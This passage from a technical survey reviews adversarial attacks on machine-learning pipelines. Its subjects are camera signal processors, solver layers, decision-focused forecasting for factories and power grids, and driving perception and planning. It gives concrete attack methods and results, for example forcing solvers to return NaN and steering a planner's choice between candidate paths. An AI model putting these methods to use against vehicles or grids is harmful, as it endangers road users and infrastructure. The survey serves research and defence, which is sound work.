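Camera motion weakened the two textures that had worked at clear noon. RAUCA, the best of the published patterns, had hidden the car completely, but with camera motion the mAP rose to about 0.5. ALLUDE's own texture, optimised for the fixed elevated camera at clear noon, did no better than random noise in any of the three moving views.

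In the paper's table, CAMOU and FCA failed at clear noon and succeeded at night and in heavy rain. These results don't support the abstract's claim that weather weakened the attacks too. Random noise followed the same pattern, so an unfamiliar surface in poor light may explain much of CAMOU and FCA's success.

These results affect how to read earlier claims about physical attacks. Many studies report the share of frames in which the detector misses the object, including frames it would have missed without the attack. If Phute and colleagues had counted their 14 indeterminate cases as successes, their rate would have been 54% instead of 46.5%. A study that tests a camouflage pattern at night without a random texture for comparison can mistake an effect of the darkness for an effect of the optimisation. A high success rate from a few fixed viewpoints is poor evidence of how well an attack works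 against a camera driving past.

The experiment doesn't refute the original reports, however. CAMOU was optimised against the detector Mask R-CNN, and FCA and RAUCA against YOLOv3, so the experiment changed the detector as well as the renderer. All the tests took place in simulation. An average over a camera path also doesn't show whether the misses were consecutive, which matters for a planner that tracks objects over time.

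### The camera as a component

In a real camera, a colour filter covers the sensor, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. An image signal processor (ISP) then fills in the missing colours, adjusts the white balance, removes noise and changes the brightness curve before any detector receives the image. Each of these steps can alter a perturbation.

Noise removal can destroy an adversarial pattern. If neighbouring pixels differ from their true values by +0.02 and −0.02 in turn, averaging them cancels the change. Filling in colours can create a pattern, since fine black and white stripes may come out coloured. The brightness curve can amplify or shrink an error. A common curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2, which multiplies a small error by about 5.6 in a dark area with a brightness of 0.01, but by only about 0.5 in a bright area at 0.8.

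Camera manufacturers choose different image-processing steps, so two cameras can turn the same perturbed scene into different perturbed images. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) used this difference to attack one camera while sparing others with the same classifier. Their main targets were two hardware image signal processors (ISPs), the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, which supply no gradients.

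Phan and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate each ISP as a differentiable substitute. Its images looked right, but attacks that followed its gradients often failed on the real chip. The team then attacked the substitute, ran the attacked images through the chip and trained the substitute further on the results, so that it learned to imitate the chip on images with small adversarial changes as well as on ordinary ones.

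For the attack itself, let f be the target camera together with the classifier, t the wrong label that the attacker wants, and f₁, f₂ and so on the other cameras with the same classifier. The attacker solves

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first term pushes the classifier's prediction for the target camera's images towards the wrong label. The second penalises changes in its predictions for the other cameras' images. PGD optimises both terms using gradients from the substitutes.

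Phan and colleagues photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures from a monitor and added the changes to the raw sensor data. The attack produced the chosen wrong label in 92.2% of cases on the Movidius chip and 93.8% on the ARM chip. The same changes fooled the other chip in less than 5% of cases and never fooled two simple software ISPs. Without the second term, attacks on the two chips succeeded slightly more often, but they also fooled other ISPs in 14.5% to 39.7% of cases.

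Altering raw data requires access to the inside of the camera, but another version of the attack needs only control of the scene. The attacker alters a picture shown on a monitor, and the substitute imitates the whole path from the monitor through the lens, sensor and ISP. This attack succeeded 90% of the time on a chosen lens but fooled a camera with a different lens in less than 10% of cases. The patterns for different lenses differed in fine detail, apparently because each lens blurs some levels of detail more than others.

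A safety test with one camera can therefore miss an attack on another, even if the classifier is the same. Phan and colleagues did not test any defences. Processing the raw data with two different ISPs and comparing the labels would probably expose an attack aimed at one of them, but an attacker who knew about the check could target both.

### Patches that work on any camera

Attackers often don't know which camera they face. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues used two cameras and four phones to photograph a person carrying printed patches. A patch from 2019 hid the person from the detector in 35% of the photographs from a Canon camera and in none of those from an iPhone.

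To make a patch that works across different cameras, Wei and colleagues trained a differentiable substitute for an image signal processor, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. Their method alternates between changing the patch for 20 steps to hide people better and changing the settings for 20 steps to make the patch fail. The resulting patch succeeded in 90% to 100% of photographs, depending on the camera, with 20 photographs per camera.

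The substitute ISP accounts for only part of the improvement. A patch made without it already succeeded in 70% of cases on average, and choosing the settings at random gave 68%. The substitute helped only when the method searched for the settings that weakened the patch most.

Wei and colleagues then tested three defences on photographs of the final patch, which had a success rate of 95.8% without a defence. JPEG compression reduced this only to 93.3%. SAC, which is designed to find and remove patches, made no difference. Adversarial training of the detector reduced the rate to 0% and lowered the detector's precision on unaltered images by less than one percentage point.

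The last figure applies only to existing patches, because the researchers did not photograph any patch optimised against the retrained detector. On digital images, that detector was more precise with the patch (96.3%) than without it (84.6%). It may have learned to treat the patch as a sign that a person is present, which wouldn't help against a patch with a new design.

### Using a camera pipeline as a defence

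Since an ISP can destroy a perturbation, a defender can put an ISP in front of a classifier as protection. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) use a neural network to estimate the raw sensor data from a finished image. A second network and a conventional software ISP each turn this estimate into a new image, and the classifier, which needs no retraining, receives a weighted average of the two.

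On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, a ResNet-101 classifier with this defence scored 58.85% under FGSM and 66.17% under PGD. The best of six rival cleaning methods scored 43.85% and 50.05%. Training the networks on synthetic raw images instead of real sensor data lowered the defence's PGD score to 47.29%.

PGD did less damage than FGSM despite taking up to 100 steps, probably because Zhang and colleagues computed both attacks on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the defence would. They also tried BPDA, for which they had to modify the defence slightly. Under BPDA, the defence's accuracy fell to 38.85%, while rival defences kept between 0.03% and 6.39%.

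Even 38.85% may be too high. Zhang and colleagues included the conventional ISP partly because an attacker can't differentiate it, but it adds little protection. Removing it lowered accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 2 only from 66.02% to 65.39%. An attacker could ignore the ISP and compute exact gradients through the two networks. Exact gradients might do more damage than BPDA, as they did against DiffPure.

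An attacker can also corrupt a learned ISP. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, the Neural Invisibility Cloak, which poisons the ISP's training data so that the ISP erases chosen targets from its images. A detector later in the pipeline then receives an image without the target, so making the detector more robust would not bring the target back.

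## Forcing a solver layer to fail

Most of the attacks described so far make a program return a wrong answer, but a solver layer can also fail to return a usable one. The three-stage example fails when v reaches 2 because its last stage then divides by zero. Solver layers perform the matrix equivalent of division, and an attacker can search for an input that makes it impossible.

### How a network passes a problem to a solver

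In a program with a solver layer, a neural network reads the input and outputs the numbers that define a problem, which the solver layer then solves. A common type is the quadratic program, in which the solver looks for the vector z that

minimises ½ zᵀQz + pᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

Q and p determine how solutions are ranked, the equations Az = b must hold exactly, and the inequalities Gz ≤ h set limits on z. The network may supply any of these matrices and vectors, while the rest stay fixed. For example, if it recognises a stop sign, it might output an equation that sets the car's target speed to zero.

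To train the network, one needs the derivative of the solution z* with respect to the network's output y. The solution satisfies a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which we can write as g(z*, y) = 0. When y changes slightly, z* has to change in a way that keeps g at zero. Xu, Wang and Teng (2024), in *E2E-AT*, use the implicit function theorem to turn this into a formula:

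∂z*/∂y = −(∂g/∂z)⁻¹ (∂g/∂y).

The formula works only if the matrix ∂g/∂z has an inverse.

Suppose the solver minimises ½(z₁² + z₂²) subject to a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ = 2, and the network outputs a₁ and a₂. The solution is

z* = 2(a₁, a₂) / (a₁² + a₂²).

If the network outputs (1, 1), the solution is (1, 1). If it outputs (0.001, 0.001), the solution is (1,000, 1,000). If it outputs (0, 0), the constraint becomes 0 = 2, and the formula divides by zero. The matrix in the backward pass has determinant −(a₁² + a₂²), so the gradient fails at the same point.

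### Singular values and the condition number

A square matrix turns the set of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The singular values of the matrix are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. The largest, σ_max, is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, and the smallest, σ_min, is the least. If σ_min is zero, the matrix flattens at least one direction completely. It is then singular, which means that it has no inverse. (A matrix with m rows and n columns has as many singular values as the smaller of m and n, and here too a zero among them causes trouble.)

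Solving Az = b reverses the stretching, so an error in b can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ_min. The condition number compares the two extremes:

κ = σ_max / σ_min.

The diagonal matrix A = diag(1, 0.001) has a condition number of 1,000. For b = (1, 1), the solution of Ax = b is x = (1, 1,000), and raising the second entry of b by 0.01 raises the second entry of x by 10. The distance from A to the nearest singular matrix, where the solve fails, is A's smallest singular value, σ_min = 0.001. A matrix with a large condition number is therefore close to singular relative to its size.

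### Three ways to make the matrix singular

In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) attacked solver layers by searching for inputs that make the network output a singular matrix A. Their attacker knows the network's weights and may submit any valid input, such as any image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The aim is to make the program output NaN ("not a number"), the value that computers return for undefined results such as 0/0.

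NaN spreads easily through a pipeline, because any sum or product that includes it is also NaN. Comparisons such as "greater than" are false whenever one side is NaN, so a rule that brakes if the target speed exceeds a limit would not trigger. A program can check for NaN, but it then needs a fallback. Wong and colleagues argue that no fixed fallback is safe for a car, since the safest action depends on the traffic around it.

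They compared three attacks. All use gradient descent on the input, but each has a different goal:

- AllZeroRowCol copies the current A, replaces one row or column with zeros, and searches for an input that makes the network output this altered matrix.
- ZeroSingularValue breaks A down into its singular values and directions, sets the smallest singular value to zero and multiplies the parts back together. It then searches for an input that produces the result.
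- ConditionGrad has no target matrix and simply follows the gradient of log κ upwards.

ZeroSingularValue almost always failed in practice, although in theory it should work best because it targets the nearest singular matrix. It failed because computers store only a limited number of digits. For example, the matrix with rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) is singular, since the second row is three times the first, and its determinant is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0. In double-precision arithmetic, however, the result is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a program that divides by this number gets a huge value instead of NaN. Multiplying the parts of a matrix back together causes similar rounding errors, so the target matrix is no longer exactly singular.

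A row of zeros avoids rounding error because computers store zero exactly. ConditionGrad often stalled at a condition number that was high but not high enough to make the solver fail.

The table shows how often each attack produced NaN:

| Task | AllZeroRowCol | ZeroSingularValue | ConditionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, A is 40 by 50 | 100% | 0.67% | 85.33% |
| Synthetic data, A is 50 by 50 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
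| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 6.67% | 53.33% |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The synthetic task assigns random inputs to bins. In the Sudoku task, the network infers both the given digits and the constraints from an image of a 4 by 4 puzzle with coloured regions. The Sudoku and speed-planning results come from only 30 images each.

Less specific goals did not work on the Sudoku network. When Wong and colleagues tried to make the solver's output as large as possible, the output levelled off at about 1,700 and the condition number at about 1,000, and none of 30 images produced NaN. They also prove that a solver's output can be arbitrarily large while A stays well conditioned, so increasing the output need not bring A closer to failure. Aiming for an all-zero matrix also failed, apparently because the network could not produce one.

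The success rates in the table are weak evidence of how well subtle attacks would work, because the attacker could set each pixel to any value in its range. With some manual tuning, Wong and colleagues found some damaging images closer to the originals. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel in these images changed by more than 0.2 for Sudoku or 0.32 for traffic signs. These changes are still large by the standards of attacks on classifiers.

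### Speed planning for a car

The speed-planning program receives a photograph of a traffic sign, the car's speed, and its distances to the destination and the vehicle ahead. The network turns the sign into equations, and the solver computes an acceleration and a target speed that balance passenger comfort against progress. Fixed inequalities limit the acceleration to 14 m/s² and rule out negative speeds.

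The attacker could alter only the photograph, much as someone at the roadside can alter a sign but not the car's sensors. AllZeroRowCol still produced NaN for all 30 images. The test shows that the planner fails, but it did not include a driving simulation, so it does not show what a car would do next.

The same weakness disrupted training even without an attacker. The first version of the network used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, and only 12.8% of its undefended training runs finished successfully. Wong and colleagues attribute the failures to zero gradients, which raised the risk of division by zero, and they switched to a smoother function for the main experiment.

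The program with ReLU had another fault that is harder to notice than NaN. In 38.6% of cases, the solver returned an answer that broke its own constraints, which explicitly required a non-negative speed. The cause was qpth, the solver library used in all the experiments, which returns a number without a warning when no solution satisfies the inequalities. Another library, CVXPY, reports that the problem has no solution. Wong and colleagues also found that an equation solver in 2021 versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow could return wildly wrong results for singular matrices.

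An attacker can also make the inequalities contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, the inequalities Gz ≤ h have no solution exactly when some non-negative weights combine them into an impossible statement. For example, z ≤ 1 and −z ≤ −2 have no common solution, because adding them gives 0 ≤ −1. Wong and colleagues turned this condition into a loss and used gradient descent to find such contradictions, but they demonstrated it only for two inequalities in two variables. The attack was much slower on larger problems.

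### Raising the small singular values

To stop the NaN attacks, Wong and colleagues insert a step between the network and the solver:

1. Compute the singular values σᵢ of A.
2. If the condition number exceeds a chosen limit B, replace each σᵢ with max(σᵢ, σ_max/B).
3. Rebuild the matrix from the new singular values and the old directions, and pass it to the solver.

The new condition number is at most B. The paper's printed algorithm uses min instead of max in the second step, but the text and the proof require max. With min, a singular value of zero would stay at zero, and the matrix would remain singular.

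For A = diag(1, 0.001), b = (1, 1) and B = 100, the condition number of 1,000 is too high. The second step raises the smaller singular value from 0.001 to 1/100 = 0.01. This changes the solution from (1, 1,000) to (1, 100). The defence thus guarantees a number, but not the right number. Wong and colleagues give a limit on the error,

‖x* − x′‖ / ‖x′‖ ≤ κ(A)/B,

where x* solves the original equations and x′ solves the altered ones. In the example, the relative error is 9.0 and the limit is 10.

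When A is singular, the limit is infinite and so restricts nothing. If the second entry of A is 0 instead of 0.001, the second equation becomes 0 · x₂ = 1, which has no solution, but the defended layer still returns (1, 100).

Wong and colleagues suggest passing the error limit to later components, which can then accept or reject the answer. Another simple check is to substitute the answer into the original equations. In the example with 0.001, this gives (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), so the second equation does not hold.

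In theory, the defence fails when A is all zeros, because σ_max/B is then also zero and the matrix doesn't change. The attempt to reach such a matrix in the Sudoku task failed, which suggests that this gap is hard to exploit, but attacks on other networks might still succeed.

### Results of the defence

None of the three attacks produced NaN against the defended programs, whether B was 2, 10, 100 or 200. The effect on ordinary performance was mixed:

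| Limit B | Loss, 40 by 50 | Loss, 50 by 50 | Sudoku accuracy | Loss, speed planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.99 | 4.43 | 91% | 7,929 |
| 2 | 9.14 | 6.41 | 94% | 6.64 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 11.53 | 96% | 83.3 |
| 100 | 23.36 | 6.36 | 93% | 118 |
| 200 | 23.27 | 3.93 | 93% | 1,382 |

With the 50 by 50 matrix, three of the four limits made the loss worse, and the loss showed no steady trend as B increased. In speed planning, the average loss was far lower with the defence, but a few disastrous training runs probably account for most of the difference, since the undefended loss has a standard deviation of 38,565, nearly five times its mean. In the earlier version with ReLU, the undefended runs that finished had a lower average loss than the defended ones. An engineer would have to choose B by trial for each program.

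Two simpler defences did worse. Adding a tiny multiple of the identity matrix to A stopped the attacks in the 50 by 50 test, with a loss of 4.86. This works only for square matrices, and it can create a singular matrix if A has an eigenvalue equal to the negative of that multiple. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant didn't stop AllZeroRowCol on any of the ten models tested. The limit controls σ_max, but the solver fails because σ_min is too small.

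The attacks counted as successful only if they produced NaN. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead look for a matrix that the defence changes in a harmful way, so that the solver returns a plausible but dangerous speed. Wong and colleagues did not test this. The defence also does not repair contradictory inequalities, because it changes only A.

### Solvers with no learned parts

An attack can shift the minimum that a solver looks for even if the program contains no neural network, and Sofer and colleagues calculate the size of this shift.

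Their simplest case is least squares. The solver receives measurements x and looks for the vector s that minimises ‖x − As‖², where A is fixed and has more rows than columns. If the columns are independent, setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAs = Aᵀx, so

s* = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx = A⁺x.

The matrix A⁺ is called the pseudoinverse. If the attacker adds δ to the measurements, the solution becomes A⁺(x + δ), and the shift is

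s*_adv − s* = A⁺δ.

With a budget of ε in the 2-norm, the largest possible shift is ε‖A⁺‖₂ = ε/σ_min(A). (The paper squares the left side of this result but not the right, which is wrong in general.) If σ_min is 0.1, a change of 0.01 to the measurements can move the solution by 0.1.

Many practical problems also include a penalty that favours certain solutions:

minimise ½‖x − As‖² + ρφ(s).

If φ is the sum of absolute values, for example, the solver prefers solutions with few non-zero entries. Proximal gradient descent solves such problems by repeating

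sₜ₊₁ = Prox(Mₜsₜ + μₜAᵀx), with Mₜ = I − μₜAᵀA.

Here μₜ is the step size, and Prox is an operation that accounts for the penalty. For the sum of absolute values, it moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. Prox never increases the distance between two points. If eₜ is the error in sₜ that a change δ to the measurements causes, then

‖eₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖Mₜ‖ ‖eₜ‖ + μₜ‖A‖ ‖δ‖.

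This is the error recursion for pipelines again, with a fresh error at every iteration because x enters each time. Starting from e₀ = 0, the Lipschitz constant after T iterations is at most

C = Σₜ μₜ ‖A‖ · ‖Mₜ₊₁‖ ‖Mₜ₊₂‖ … ‖M_{T−1}‖,

with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1. In a version of the solver with learned parameters, a learned matrix takes the place of Aᵀ, and training can change C.

Suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.1, the step size is 1 and there is no penalty. Then ‖M‖ is 0.99, and the bound after five iterations is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴ = 4.9. The true constant at that point is 1, compared with 10 for the exact solution. Stopping early therefore makes this solver ten times less sensitive, but in the direction with singular value 0.1, it has covered only 4.9% of the distance to the solution.

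### The effect of training the solver

Sofer and colleagues tested these ideas on a solver that had to recover signals with 1,500 entries, only five of them non-zero, from 256 noisy measurements. They measured how far an attack moved the solution, averaged over 1,200 trials for each attack budget. The attacks moved the solutions of both ISTA, a form of proximal gradient descent, and ADMM, which splits the problem into alternating steps, with minor differences between the two.

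They then limited ISTA to five iterations and learned its parameters from data. With ordinary training, this version was more sensitive to attack than the original solver run to convergence. Adversarial training reduced the sensitivity and also lowered the Lipschitz bound C, which it did not explicitly target. When the training attacks were small, it caused little or no loss of accuracy on clean measurements. When they were larger, the loss was about a tenth of the damage done by an attack.

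For ADMM, by contrast, ordinary training made the solver less sensitive than the original. Learning a solver's parameters from data can therefore make it more or less robust, but adversarial training made both solvers more robust.

In another test, the solver adjusted a transmitter's antennas to maximize the data rate. An attack that altered the solver's information about the radio channel lowered the rate as much as raising the noise power by over 50% would have. The attack was not especially subtle. Its budget was 0.15, and a budget of 0.2 reportedly changed the size of the channel data by up to 32.9%.

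### When a larger forecasting error does less harm

Many programs predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity prices, and pass it to a solver that makes a decision. Regret is the true cost of that decision minus the lowest possible cost. Ordinary training aims to make the predictions accurate, while decision-focused learning trains the predictor to reduce regret, usually by differentiating through the solver.

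A large prediction error may cause no regret. Suppose a factory must use 2 MWh of electricity over two hours, with between 0.5 and 1.5 MWh in each. The true prices are €40 and €60 per MWh. The cheapest schedule uses 1.5 MWh in the first hour and 0.5 in the second, which costs €90. If an attacker lowers both forecasts by €30, the schedule stays the same because the first hour still looks cheaper. If the attacker swaps the forecasts, each is wrong by only €20, but the factory uses most of its electricity in the expensive hour and pays €110, so the regret is €20.

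*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) found the same effect in a more realistic test. A neural network predicted German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power, and a solver used the predictions to schedule a factory's production. One attack altered the network's inputs to make the price forecast as wrong as possible, while another tried to mirror the day's prices around their average. The first attack caused forecasting errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack did, but the mirror attack cost the factory more.

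The scheduling problem is a linear program, in which the cost and the constraints are linear. The possible schedules form a shape with flat sides, and if there is a single best schedule, it lies at a corner. A change in prices changes the schedule only if it is large enough to make another corner cheaper. Raising or lowering all prices by the same amount never does this, because the factory's total consumption is fixed.

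Without an attack, flexible scheduling saved the most flexible factory 8.3% of its electricity costs. Kortmann and Cramer judged that changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations to the network's inputs could go unnoticed. Under such attacks, factories kept about 90% of their savings. At 0.5 standard deviations, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible factories, which had adapted their schedules most closely to the false prices.

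The 90% figure could be too optimistic because the mirror attack is a rule of thumb that doesn't use the solver's constraints. Kortmann and Cramer call for attacks that take the solver's sensitivity into account. The exact derivative would help little here because it is zero until the best schedule jumps to another corner, so an attacker would need a smooth substitute, as in BPDA.

### Attacks on decision-focused learning

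Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, used such substitutes to attack ten decision-focused methods. One FGSM attack increased the prediction error, and the other increased the regret. The tests covered finding the shortest path across a game map, choosing investments, and selecting the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit (the knapsack problem).

On the knapsack problem, methods with low regret before the attack held up best when the attacker targeted predictions and worst when the attacker targeted regret. The reverse was true of methods with high initial regret. Farhat suggests that training a predictor to make good decisions also helps the attacker find bad ones.

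Gradient masking is another possible explanation. The attack on regret took a single step and used the smooth substitute from each method's own training. If that substitute was a poor guide to good decisions, it was probably a poor guide for the attacker too. An attack with more steps and several different substitutes could help determine whether masking explains the result.

On the other two problems, all the methods were fairly robust to both attacks, and their predictions were closer to the true values. Farhat concludes that the most vulnerable models are those that make good decisions from inaccurate predictions.

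Attackers can also target the training data. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) reports that such attacks work but take a lot of computation, since the attacker has to solve the optimisation problem repeatedly. An attacker can avoid some of this computation by designing the attack for a predictor trained in the ordinary way, because these attacks also work against decision-focused models.

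Recent work on power grids traces the damage further down the pipeline. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who alters public weather data and can query the demand forecaster but doesn't know its parameters. The altered data leads to a false forecast, which disrupts the plan for restoring power after an outage. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) in forecasters whose output determines how a grid operates.

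Some grid programs replace the solver itself with a neural network that imitates it. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, altered the training data of three such networks, which choose how much each power plant should generate. The attacker could change each demand value by up to 75%, which is a very large budget. The cost gap is the average difference from the best possible cost, as a share of that cost. The violation is the average distance from the nearest solution that satisfies the grid's constraints:

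| Method | Cost gap before | Cost gap after | Violation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for broken constraints | 11.4% | 220% | 30.0 |
| DC3, which corrects the output step by step | 1.7% | 277% | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC, which allows only valid outputs | 3.8% | 11.0% | 0 |

LOOP-LC's outputs stayed valid under attack, as guaranteed, but its cost gap nearly tripled. Like the limit on the condition number, this guarantee doesn't ensure a good decision.

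### Training for robust decisions

Xu and colleagues apply adversarial training to the predictor and solver together. At each training step, an attack uses gradients through the solver to search for the input change that leads to the most costly decision. The attack can also change numbers in the optimisation problem that the predictor does not supply, such as a generator's running costs, since these may differ between training and use. A setting α balances performance on ordinary and attacked data.

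They also show how to find the exact worst case for some programs. If the network uses ReLU and the solver layer is a suitable quadratic program, linear constraints and 0-or-1 variables can describe both. A specialised solver can then search all the possibilities, whereas PGD may miss the worst case. The computation becomes difficult for large programs.

Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*, train the predictor against the highest regret that could result from errors in the recorded costs or from changed conditions after training. In their experiments, this lowered regret and gave more stable solutions than earlier robust methods. Protecting against these errors and changes is a different goal from resisting an attacker who alters the predictor's inputs.

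## From perception to planning in driving systems

Driving systems are pipelines whose final output controls a car. In a modular system, engineers build and train the parts separately. A detector turns camera images and lidar measurements (distances found with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and sizes. A tracker links these detections over time into tracks, a predictor estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path. People can read and check what the parts pass to each other.

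In an end-to-end system, the parts exchange learned feature values instead of lists of objects, and training adjusts all the parts together. The gradient of an error in the planned path passes back through every part to the camera image, and an attacker with white-box access can use it too. In a modular system, the gradient often doesn't reach the image because some steps have no useful derivative. One such step is a tracker's assignment of detections to tracks.

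*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common argument for end-to-end systems, that modular ones suffer from error propagation because their parts are not optimised jointly. Attacks on both designs can partly test this claim.

### Perception errors that score well and cause crashes

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that barely affect perception test results but make a planner fail. In the CARLA simulator, they gave a tracker the true positions of the surrounding cars with chosen errors added. An error could shift a car, rotate it or remove it for one time step. The tracker passed its results to either a planner that optimises a path or one that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead.

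The search treated the planners as black boxes:

1. Hide one car for the whole scenario and check whether the planner breaks a driving rule, for instance by colliding. Do this for each car in turn.
2. For each car whose absence causes a failure, shorten the hidden period by repeated halving until it is barely long enough.
3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and angle. Keep the change if the perception score rises and the planner still fails.
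4. Repeat step 3.

The perception score was the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines the accuracy of detection with errors in position, orientation and other properties. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the highest-scoring failures that the search found when it maximised this score:

| Scenario | Planner | Missed detections | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
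| Following a car | Lane-following | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | Lane-following | 67 of 682 | under 0.01 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stopped car | Optimising | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | Optimising | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn | Optimising | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

For comparison, Sadeghi and colleagues scored BEVFusion, a strong detector, on real recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Most of the failing sequences scored higher than 99% of BEVFusion's results. The errors clustered around the moments when the cars came close to each other, and the search left cars not involved in the collision almost unchanged. Some attacks misled the tracker by shifting a car's reported position step by step.

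The researchers then randomly changed the failing sequences by adding or removing detections and shifting positions. The share that still caused a failure fell quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. They concluded that these errors are isolated, meaning most similar errors are harmless. The search itself probably causes part of this isolation, because it keeps improving the perception score as long as the planner still fails. It therefore tends to end at the edge of the failing region, where a small change can easily restore safe driving.

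### Testing components separately

A perception score gives a detection the same weight whether or not the plan depends on it. In the left turn, the single missed detection was 0.3% of the total, so it barely changes a score averaged over the whole scenario.

Sadeghi and colleagues also used a version of the score designed with planning in mind. It penalises the longest unbroken period in which a car goes undetected, because a tracker can bridge short gaps. This did not solve the problem, because the search replaced missed detections with position errors. In the overtaking scenario, it caused a crash with 2 missed detections out of 341 and a score of 0.97.

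Random testing can also miss such errors. Before the attack, the researchers tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. One hundred clean runs rule out a collision rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but a car that crashed in 1% of left turns would be unusable. Under a statistical model of BEVFusion's mistakes, the failing sequences were also fairly likely compared with the detector's real errors. This doesn't give the probability of a crash, which depends on how many such sequences exist, and nobody can count them all.

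Testing a component therefore requires searching for harmful errors as well as measuring an average score. Sadeghi and colleagues compare their method to fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program unusual inputs to find bugs. Their method finds weaknesses in the planner, but it doesn't show that anyone could trigger them from outside, because no one altered a camera image or a lidar scan to make a real detector produce these exact errors.

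### Deceiving the predictor by driving

An attacker can also mislead a driving system without touching its sensors, by driving another car in an unusual way. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) attacked an autonomous car's predictor in this way. Earlier attacks changed only the other car's past positions to make the forecast as wrong as possible. These attacks sometimes failed because the altered past left the other car unable to make its intended turn, so the forecast that it would not turn was correct.

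Schumann and colleagues therefore alter the past and the future together. They work out the acceleration a and the curvature κ (how sharply the car turns) behind a recorded path, change these with PGD, and recompute the path. The speed v and heading θ at each step follow from

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt, θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt,

so limits on a and κ rule out movements that a real car couldn't make. One version of the attack searches for a path that ends in a collision while the predictor forecasts a safe one. It significantly increased prediction errors and collision rates for a modern predictor. A perfect detector wouldn't help here, since the attacker's car really is where the detector places it.

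### Noise at the boundaries between modules

UniAD, an end-to-end driving system from 2023, has separate modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy (which areas other objects will fill) and planning, but trains them together. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise to the camera images and to four sets of internal values: the features of tracked objects, the map features, the predicted motion of other road users and the car's own intended motion. They didn't add noise to the occupancy map because UniAD uses it only in a final correction that has no derivative.

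The attack runs the whole model forward, adds up the errors of all five modules, and subtracts a penalty for the size of the noise. A backward pass then gives the gradient for every set of noise at once, and the attack updates them all in the style of PGD, ten times in total. Wang and colleagues compared it with two attacks on the images alone, which had a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The test used nuScenes recordings. Tracking accuracy is a standard score for which higher is better, and the planning error is the average distance from the path that the human driver took:

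| Attack | Tracking accuracy | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One pattern for all images | 0.231 | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| A new pattern for each image | 0.008 | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise at every boundary | 0.000 | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the severe planning errors to error accumulation, but the table doesn't isolate this effect. The strongest image attack had already destroyed the tracking, so adding noise at the boundaries between modules could hardly make the tracking worse, yet it nearly doubled the planning error. Much of that increase probably came from noise inserted just before the planner rather than from errors that grew along the pipeline. Attacking one boundary at a time would show how much an early error grows.

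The boundary attack also needs access to the car's computer while it is running. Someone with that much access could change the planned path directly, so the attack is mainly useful for finding which internal values a defender should protect.

### Attacking the choice between candidate paths

Many newer planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of them. All four crop the images from three cameras, join them into one wide picture and shrink it. A network converts this picture into features arranged like a top-down map. Small networks called scoring heads then score every candidate path, and the planner returns the highest-scoring path. No later step checks whether that path leads into another car.

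Cropping, joining and resizing are all differentiable, so a gradient can pass through them to the original camera pixels. Choosing the highest score is not. To compute the gradient, the attack replaces the choice with a weighted average of all the paths,

τ̂ = Σᵥ pᵥ τᵥ, with pᵥ = exp(βℓᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(βℓⱼ),

where τᵥ is candidate path v, ℓᵥ is its score, and β sets how strongly the average favours high scores.

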